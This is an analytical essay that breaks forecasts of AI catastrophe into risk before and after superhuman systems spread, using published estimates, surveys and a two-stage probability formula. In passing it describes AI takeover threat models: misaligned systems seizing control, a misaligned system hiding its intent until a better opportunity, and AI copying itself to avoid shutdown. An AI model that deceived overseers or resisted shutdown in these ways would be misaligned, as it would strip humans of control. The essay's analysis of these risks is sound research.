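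According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts judged that 18 of the 24 kinds of risk each had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. These estimates give a rough date for the harm but don't show how many actors would have superhuman systems by then. The categories also overlap. If competition leads a company to release an AI with dangerous capabilities and somebody uses it to make a weapon, the disaster could count under three headings.

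### What would settle the order

To show whether failure comes before or after the spread, a list needs three entries for each scenario: the date of the point of no return, the number of independent actors with comparable superhuman systems on that date, and whether there was an earlier incident from which people recovered. Four of the stories would look roughly like this:

| Story | Point of no return | Actors with comparable superhuman systems | Earlier incident |
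| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | End of December 2027 | One | Warning signs inside the company, but no recovery |
| Kasirzadeh's collapse | By 2040, if civilization never recovers | None | Many smaller disruptions |
| Production Web, fast version | By the second year | Several | None that people treat as a warning |
| Fooled sensors | Unclear | Probably many | Frauds and other failures that people repair |

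A catastrophe comes after the spread if two or more actors have superhuman systems when it happens, and before the spread otherwise. If it comes after, asking Critch and Russell's question about unified creators can help show whether particular systems are to blame.

The date of a catastrophe can be a range. Suppose that in Christiano's "whimper" scenario, people gradually lose control between 2035 and 2045. If a second developer has a comparable superhuman system by 2033, the catastrophe comes after the spread, whichever year we choose. If the second system arrives in 2040, the order is unclear, and an accurate list would leave it open.

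Deciding which systems are comparable is harder. Agent-5 is much stronger than DeepCent-2, which is only mildly superhuman when it appears in early 2028, but Agent-5 still has to bargain with it. One reasonable test is whether a rival's system could seriously reduce the leader's chance of taking over. By that test, a system with good defenses might count as comparable even if a stronger one that the leader could quickly disable does not.

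The entry for earlier incidents needs to record what people changed afterward, as well as whether an incident happened. A cyberattack that led every major developer to keep its training runs off the internet would affect the later danger differently from one that led governments to hand their defenses over to AI.

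## How timing changes the probability of catastrophe

Suppose somebody puts the chance of catastrophe before superhuman systems spread to competing actors at 20%, and the chance of catastrophe afterward at 40%. If the 40% is a share of all possible futures, the total is 60%. If it applies only to futures in which humanity gets through the early stage, the total is 52%, because just 80 futures in 100 get that far. The second reading gives a two-stage formula:

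total risk = early risk + (1 − early risk) × late risk among survivors

"Survivors" here means futures in which people have not passed the point of no return when the systems spread.

Late catastrophe can be more likely than early catastrophe only if early risk is below 50%. If early risk is 10%, late catastrophe is more likely when its probability, given survival of the early stage, exceeds about 11%. If early risk is 35%, that threshold rises to about 54%.

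Removing one risk also lowers the total probability of catastrophe by less than the size of that risk. In the example above, removing all the early risk would lower the total from 52% to 40%, a drop of 12 points rather than 20, because some of the futures that avoided an early catastrophe would still have a late one. Removing all the late risk instead would lower the total to 20%.

The formula is true by definition and provides no evidence about either stage. Sienicki and Sienicki give the same warning about their own formula for the routes to catastrophe, which they call a probability identity. The result of the two-stage formula depends entirely on the two numbers someone enters.

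### Dangers that pass and dangers that stay

The early stage ends when a second actor gets a comparable system, perhaps within months, while the later stage has no natural end. A low risk that lasts for decades can therefore add up to a higher total probability of catastrophe than a severe but brief one.

The table compares a hazard rate of 5% in the first year that halves every year afterward with one that stays at 2%.

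| Years | Hazard starts at 5% and halves yearly | Hazard stays at 2% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 2% |
| 5 | 9% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 18% |
| 35 | 10% | 51% |

Someone can believe that the first superhuman system will be the most dangerous thing humanity ever builds and still expect most of the risk to come later. If the year of the first system carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and each of the next 35 years carries 2%, the total risk is about 56%, of which 46 percentage points come after the first year.

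*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) distinguishes state hazard, the danger of having a model of a given capability in the world, from step hazard, the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. State hazard builds up over time, and step hazard builds up with each advance. A pause in development therefore prevents new step hazard, but state hazard from existing models continues to build up.

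Competition could increase both the risk from training new models and the risk from living with them. Suppose each new frontier model adds a 0.5% risk of catastrophe, and living with such models adds another 1% each year. One developer that trains two models a year would create a yearly risk of about 2%. Five such developers would create a yearly risk of about 6%, even if the risk from living with the models stayed at 1%. The increase would be smaller if the later developers mostly repeated steps that another developer had already taken safely.

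The paper starts from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, in which people have a 75% chance of losing control during a full-speed takeoff. The cumulative hazard H, the sum of the monthly hazard rates, makes it easier to split such a figure into parts. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A hazard of 1% a month for a year gives an H of 0.12 and a probability of about 11%. The 75% in the example corresponds to an H of about 1.39.

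*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) uses the same 75% and assumes that half of the cumulative hazard is state risk and that three quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in the second half of capability development. This gives a 29% risk in the first half of the takeoff and a 65% risk in the second if no catastrophe occurs in the first. These halves don't correspond to the periods before and after the spread, but the calculation shows that a single overall probability can hide large differences in risk between stages.

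A slower takeoff isn't automatically safer. If the takeoff lasted twice as long and nobody learned anything about safety, the state risk would double and the total risk of catastrophe would rise from 75% to 87.5%. If researchers used the extra time to halve every hazard, the total would fall to 65%. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* notes that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces hazard, so we can't tell which result is closer to the truth.

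Some economic models assume that the hazard grows over time. In one version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), AI runs the economy without reducing existential risks, and the yearly chance of extinction rises in proportion to the logarithm of consumption. If consumption grows at a steady percentage, the hazard rises by the same amount each year. The expected time to extinction is √(π / 2εg), where g is the growth rate and ε is how strongly consumption affects the risk. With ε at 0.01, growth of 3% a year gives about 72 years, and growth of 30% gives about 23. These results depend on the assumed link between wealth and danger, which nobody has observed for AI. But if more competition always meant faster growth, the world would face roughly this kind of late hazard.

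### Whether the same danger can return

Governments that race to build AGI often assume that getting it first, and under control, would end the danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that it wouldn't. They list five ways in which AGI could cause a catastrophe:

- Misaligned systems take over.
- Somebody uses an aligned system to dominate the world.
- A country starts a war to stop a rival from getting AGI.
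- Many smaller disruptions add up until society collapses.
- People gradually hand over power to systems that each do what their users want.

Aligning the systems would directly remove only the first of these. The winner of a race would still have to worry about the other four, which would limit what it could safely do with those systems.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that the risks "are not one-shot". A developer might align the first AGI well enough to avoid disaster, and a more powerful system might still go wrong years later. People might prevent catastrophic misuse for a decade and then fail once the technology, the institutions or the people in charge have changed.

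If each of the five catastrophes had an independent 5% chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be 23%. Removing misalignment would lower it to 19%. If all five could happen again in a second stage at the same odds, the chance of at least one across both stages would be 40%. Some of these catastrophes would be survivable, because the paper's definition of catastrophe includes any event that kills at least 100 million people or is comparably bad.

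This is compatible with Yudkowsky's claim that humanity gets only one try. An irrecoverable failure can happen only once, but people may have to avoid it many times, with a different system each time.

The argument shows that the later hazard isn't zero, but not that it stays high. Aligned AI might help people deter misuse, settle disputes and notice when they were losing influence, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum partly accept. A government with an unbeatable lead could also stop anyone else from building such systems, which would end the competition but leave everybody dependent on that government.

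Racing has two opposing effects on the probability of catastrophe. In the 75% example, developing AI twice as fast would halve the state risk and lower the total to 65%, if nothing else changed. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that developers would then have only half as long to use each generation of AI for safety research, so they would know less when they reached each new level. If that raised every hazard by half, the total would be 79%, slightly above the original 75%.

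### Why survival is evidence

The late risk in the two-stage formula is the risk people would face after surviving the early stage. It may differ a good deal from the late risk someone would estimate today, because surviving the early stage would be evidence about how hard the problem is.

Suppose alignment is either easy or hard, with equal odds. If it is easy, early risk is 5% and late risk among survivors is 10%. If it is hard, the figures are 60% and 70%. Here is what would happen in 2,000 possible futures:

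| | Alignment is easy | Alignment is hard | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Futures at the start | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Catastrophe before the spread | 50 | 600 | 650 |
| Survive the early stage | 950 | 400 | 1,350 |
| Catastrophe after the spread | 95 | 280 | 375 |
| No catastrophe | 855 | 120 | 975 |

Before the early stage, alignment has a 50% chance of being easy. Among the 1,350 futures that survive that stage, alignment is easy in 70%. The late risk is 10% if alignment is easy and 70% if it is hard, so the expected late risk falls from 40% to 28%. The total risk across both stages is 51%. Combining the average early risk with the original 40% late risk would give 60%.

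If the same difficulty causes the danger in both stages, an estimate of late risk that ignores the evidence from surviving the first system will usually be too high. The error grows with how closely the stages are linked. If the later danger came entirely from competition between owners of obedient systems, surviving the first system would provide little evidence about it.

The link could run the other way. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that learning that a misaligned takeover is unrealistic might increase the probability of catastrophic misuse, since an obedient system is more useful to a would-be dictator. If late risk is 50% where alignment is easy and 30% where it is hard, and the early risks are the same as before, surviving the early period raises the expected late risk from 40% to 44%.

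A future that avoids early catastrophe only because of an emergency measure is also more likely to fail later than one that avoids it because alignment is easy. In the table, 600 of the 650 early catastrophes happen where alignment is hard. If an emergency measure prevented all 650 without making alignment any easier, 425 of those futures (65%) would still fail later. Such a measure would help much more if people used the extra time to solve alignment.

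In practice, people may not know whether they have survived, because a misaligned system that is waiting for a better opportunity looks much like a safe one. If the chance of a quiet first year is 99% when alignment is easy and 90% when it is hard, a quiet year raises the probability that alignment is easy only from 50% to 52%. The strong evidence in the example comes from getting through the whole stage with people still in control, which nobody can observe directly.

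### Critch's estimate

Critch's 2024 figures fit the formula well. They put the probability of extinction through one of the first few AGI systems at 35% and the probability of extinction later at a further 50%. Both are shares of all futures, so the total probability of extinction is 85%, and later extinction accounts for 59% of that total. On these figures, the probability of later extinction is 77% in the 65% of futures where humanity survives the first systems.

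Critch's 50% covers only futures without an early loss of control, so he doesn't count any future twice. He said he had hoped the word "additional" would make this clear, since "one does not generally add probabilities unless the underlying events are disjoint".

The post now places 80% of the later risk between 2030 and 2040. That is 40 points, which fits the 50% figure. When Critch quoted the same passage in a comment, it gave 44 points, which would be 80% of 55%.

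In the comments on the post, Critch put the chance that everyone is dead by 2050 at about 85%. The post gives dates for only 68 of those 85 percentage points, 28 early and 40 late. For the comment to be right, the extinction covered by nearly all of the other 17 points would also have to happen by 2050.

Critch asked readers to treat the figures as a forecast they could change. The formula gives an idea of where a change would matter most, if the two risks are otherwise unconnected:

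| Change to Critch's estimate | Total risk |
| --- | --- |
| No change | 85% |
| Halve the early risk | 81% |
| Remove the early risk | 77% |
| Halve the late risk among survivors | 60% |
| Remove the late risk | 35% |

On these numbers, halving the late risk does more good than eliminating the early risk. Which one to work on also depends on how hard each is to reduce, and one may be much easier than the other. Critch thought regulation could reduce the early risk by banning fully automated AI research while allowing most other uses of AI.

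Readers disagreed about the 35% estimate of early risk. One shared Critch's view that the gradual danger is probably at least as large as the early one, partly because near-term AI might be easy to oversee and frightened people would prevent an intelligence explosion. Another replied that the leaders of the big AI companies are excited about an intelligence explosion and trying to cause one. If the second reader is right, early risk might be well above 35%, and the later stage would look less important simply because fewer futures would reach it.

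Time has also passed since Critch wrote. Suppose the 28 points he assigned to the years before 2030 are spread evenly over 2025 to 2029, and humanity can still prevent the catastrophe at the end of 2026. That removes about 11 points. Rescaling the remaining probabilities gives an early risk of 27%, a late risk of 56% and a total of 83%. Two safe years barely change the total but raise the late risk's share of it from 59% to 68%. This calculation probably exaggerates the effect, because Critch expected the danger to come with AGI and put most of his probability for its arrival after 2025.

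### Christiano's estimate

Christiano also published a set of probabilities in 2023, for what would happen within about ten years of AI becoming powerful enough to make human labor obsolete:

| Outcome | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| AI that humans build takes over | 15% |
| That AI doesn't take over, but it builds smarter AI and there is a takeover later | 7% |
| Most people die for other reasons, such as a more destructive war | 9% |
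| Humanity ruins its future in another way, such as a permanent dystopia | 15% |
| All irreversible failures | 46% |

The first two rows add up to a 22% chance of AI takeover. They look like early and late risk because they come in order. By Christiano's own dividing line, 85% of futures avoid the first kind of takeover, and the risk of a later takeover in those futures is about 8%.

But the line between the 15% and the 7% depends on who built the AI, not on how many actors have it. If ten companies each ran a superhuman system that people designed, and one of those systems took over, that would belong to the 15% even though it came after the spread. The 7% could include a takeover before the spread, in which one company's system made human thinkers obsolete, designed its successor and lost control of the world to it before any rival caught up.

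The other 24 percentage points of risk could also belong to either stage. A war over AI might start before anyone had a superhuman system, and a permanent dystopia might follow decades of competition. Christiano's published numbers are therefore consistent with an early risk anywhere from almost zero to almost 46%.

In replies to readers, Christiano guessed that if nobody made any effort to prevent takeover, the chance of takeover by human-built AI would be about 50% instead of 15%. If nobody ever made an effort, the chance of an eventual takeover might be 80% to 90%, provided nothing else went wrong first. By the two-stage formula, the risk of a later takeover would then be 60% to 80% if the first stage passed without one. So his low figure for later takeover seems to depend heavily on people continuing to work on the problem after the first systems turn out to be safe. He warned that "no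 effort" isn't a fully coherent idea, since selling a product that works already requires some.

Another reader asked whether the 15% probability of ruining the future in other ways deserved more attention. One answer was that people today can probably do less about this risk, because it would come later, when humanity had already had the help of a huge amount of superhuman labor. This is a good reason to discount work on late risks, but only if the AI giving the help is trustworthy and people can still act on its advice.

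### What researchers said in 2020

The average shares for different takeover scenarios come from an August 2020 survey sent to 135 prominent researchers in AI safety and governance, 75 of whom replied. The median share was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five named scenarios and 20% for "other". These medians add up to less than 100% because each comes from a different respondent.

Individual answers varied much more than the medians. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. For the lone superintelligence, the middle half of the answers ran from 5% to 20%. Respondents also rated their confidence on a scale from 0 to 6, and the median rating was 2.

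About 69% had lowered their estimate for the lone superintelligence scenario since they entered the field. The organizers pointed out that these people may have come to think something else would happen first, rather than finding the scenario less plausible in itself. If the risk of an early catastrophe rises from 10% to 50%, and the risk of a late one stays at 40% among worlds that survive the early stage, the overall probability of a late catastrophe falls from 36% to 20%. Early scenarios likewise become less probable if a war or a pandemic becomes more likely to happen before them.

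### A tree of scenarios

A team that entered a 2023 contest on AI forecasts used public forecasts and a model of when AGI might come to estimate a 26% chance of an AGI-related catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2070. They then sorted those catastrophes by how intense competition was, how fast takeoff was, whether one system or many emerged, and whether the AI was aligned.

| Competition and takeoff | Share of catastrophes | Unipolar | Misaligned if unipolar | Misaligned if multipolar |
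| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intense, fast | 30% | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| Intense, slow | 30% | 30% | 60% | 65% |
| Mild, fast | 12% | 75% | 65% | 70% |
| Mild, slow | 28% | 50% | 50% | 55% |

Multiplying the tree's inputs gives exactly 50% each for unipolar and multipolar outcomes, although the team described the tree as leaning toward unipolar ones. About 64% of the catastrophes involve misaligned AI. These figures are conditional on a catastrophe having happened, so they aren't forecasts of how intense competition will be in general.

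The team then estimated how often each kind of catastrophe would involve people losing control of the AI, and how often humanity could recover:

| | People lose control of the AI | Other causes | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanity can't recover | 5.7% | 6.0% | 11.7% |
| Humanity recovers | 3.3% | 10.9% | 14.3% |
| Total | 9.1% | 16.9% | 26.0% |

A survivable catastrophe is slightly more likely than an existential one in this model. But 63% of the catastrophes in which people lose control are permanent, compared with 36% of the others.

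The tree comes closer than most to separating what happens before the spread from what happens after it. It counts a world as unipolar if the leading AI achieves unbeatable dominance before its nearest competitor reaches AGI, so it compares takeover time with lead time. But a 50% chance of a unipolar world doesn't mean that half the risk is early. The owner of a dominant, aligned AI might misuse it twenty years after winning. In a world that would have become multipolar, the leader's AI might help somebody start a fatal pandemic before the second AGI arrived. To separate early and late risk, the tree would need a date on each branch as well as a description of how it ends.

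Herrington's *We made a map of the doom debate* presents a 2026 website where users enter their own probabilities for a tree of AI dangers and compare them with other people's. The website calculates how much revising any one number would change the total, and which disagreement between two people matters most. The tree's main division is between danger from a single dominant AI and danger from several. A takeover by one of five rival systems could therefore go on the "single AI" branch, and the tree doesn't record when the rivals arrived.

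### Estimates since 2025

In *My AI Opinions*, a recent post on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander estimates the risk in two parts. He defines the point of no return as the moment when people could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them, whether or not any AI wants to. He gives a 20% chance that the first AIs past that point will want humanity gone. If they don't eliminate people, he gives an additional 30% chance that humanity permanently loses much of its potential, because of partly misaligned AI, an abhorrent regime, or a war or engineered disease on the way to superintelligence.

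The formula gives a total of 20% + 80% × 30%, or 44%. Alexander's overall "p(doom)" is 20%, which seems to count only the elimination of humanity. The 44% figure is more comparable with estimates of existential risk, because those usually include a permanent loss of control over the future.

Neither part corresponds exactly to the risk before or after superhuman systems spread. The 30% includes wars that could happen before any such system exists. In the scenario Alexander considers most likely, superintelligence first appears inside laboratories in the late 2030s and spreads very quickly. The point of no return comes around the same time, and the "first AIs" past that point might belong to one company or several.

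Alexander also estimates that during a thirty-year pause in AI development, humanity would have a 5% chance of destroying itself with biological weapons, a 5% chance with nuclear weapons and a 5% chance through social decline. If these risks are independent, they combine to about 14%, or roughly half a percentage point a year. A pause would therefore have to lower AI risk by more than that to improve humanity's overall chances. He still favors a pause, partly because it might be much shorter. At the same yearly rate, a five-year pause would carry a risk of about 2.5%.

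Most recent surveys collect a single overall estimate of the risk from each respondent. In February 2026, 59 people who had signed up for a meeting of leaders in existential risk estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25%, the mean was 34%, and the answers ranged from 5% to 95%. People who expected AGI sooner tended to give slightly higher figures. The survey had no question about how many actors would have the technology at the time of the catastrophe. Most respondents had chosen to work on these dangers, so their average is weak evidence of what experts in general believe.

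In 2023, the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute found a disagreement about timing when it brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 skeptics, most of whom had strong forecasting records. The worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, while the skeptics' was 0.12%. For a broader set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the medians were 40% and 30%. The worried group placed most of this risk before 2100, while the skeptics spread theirs more evenly over the millennium.

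The skeptics and the worried group both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. But the skeptics' median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the worried group. The skeptics therefore seem to expect people to live alongside very capable AI for centuries without losing control. Whatever danger they see is mostly spread over that period, when rivals would almost certainly have such AI too.

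The institute's earlier forecasting tournament makes it possible to estimate how people expect the hazard to change. It asked for the risk by 2030, 2050 and 2100, and the differences give average yearly hazard rates:

| Median forecast | 2030 to 2050 | 2050 to 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI experts: AI kills over 10% of people | 0.24% a year | 0.15% a year |
| AI experts: extinction from AI | 0.054% a year | 0.039% a year |
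| Top forecasters: AI kills over 10% of people | 0.036% a year | 0.028% a year |
| Top forecasters: extinction from AI | 0.0015% a year | 0.007% a year |

The AI experts' hazard falls after 2050, as we would expect if part of the danger came from a transition that humanity had survived by then in most futures. But the later period is longer, so more of the experts' estimated risk of mass death comes after 2050 than before, even at the lower rate. The top forecasters' extinction hazard rises more than fourfold but stays tiny. These rates come from group medians, which may not match any one person's beliefs, and the forecasts were already several years old by the end of 2026.

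The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* surveys an expert panel on a similar question, about catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity, and many of its questions specify how fast AI progresses. If such a survey also specified how many developers have comparable systems, it could directly compare early and late risk. It would still need a separate question about recovery, because humanity could survive the loss of a tenth of its population.

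### What these guesses can support

Probabilities like Critch's and Christiano's can show whether a person's beliefs are consistent. Someone who puts the early risk at 60% and also says that most of the danger comes later is contradicting themselves. The probabilities can also show where two people disagree. Two people might both put the total risk at 50% while one puts the early risk at 45% and the other at 5%, and they would learn very different things from the first ten years of superhuman AI.

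These estimates are much too rough to support small differences. Christiano said that his figures had about half a significant digit, and that he might answer 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. Only his 15% estimate for takeover by human-built AI was closely related to his work, and he advised people not to rely even on that. Critch's early danger would become larger than his later one if the early risk were 44% instead of 35%, with the same late risk among survivors, or if that late risk were 50% instead of 77%. Both changes are well within the day-to-day variation that Christiano describes in his own answers.

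Longer discussion doesn't reliably narrow the range of estimates. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's study discussed the question over eight weeks, with skeptics spending a median of 80 hours and the worried group 31. They learned to summarize each other's arguments well, but their estimates barely moved closer. One of the best questions they found for reducing the disagreement by 2030 was whether evaluators such as METR would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap.

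Agreement between estimates isn't strong evidence that they are right, because the people who make them read one another's work and often start from the same scenarios. Nobody can check an estimate of existential catastrophe against past cases, as weather forecasters can with rain. People can check some parts of the calculation, such as how many months separate the leading developers, how often AI systems try to evade control, and whether companies that discover such attempts fix the causes.
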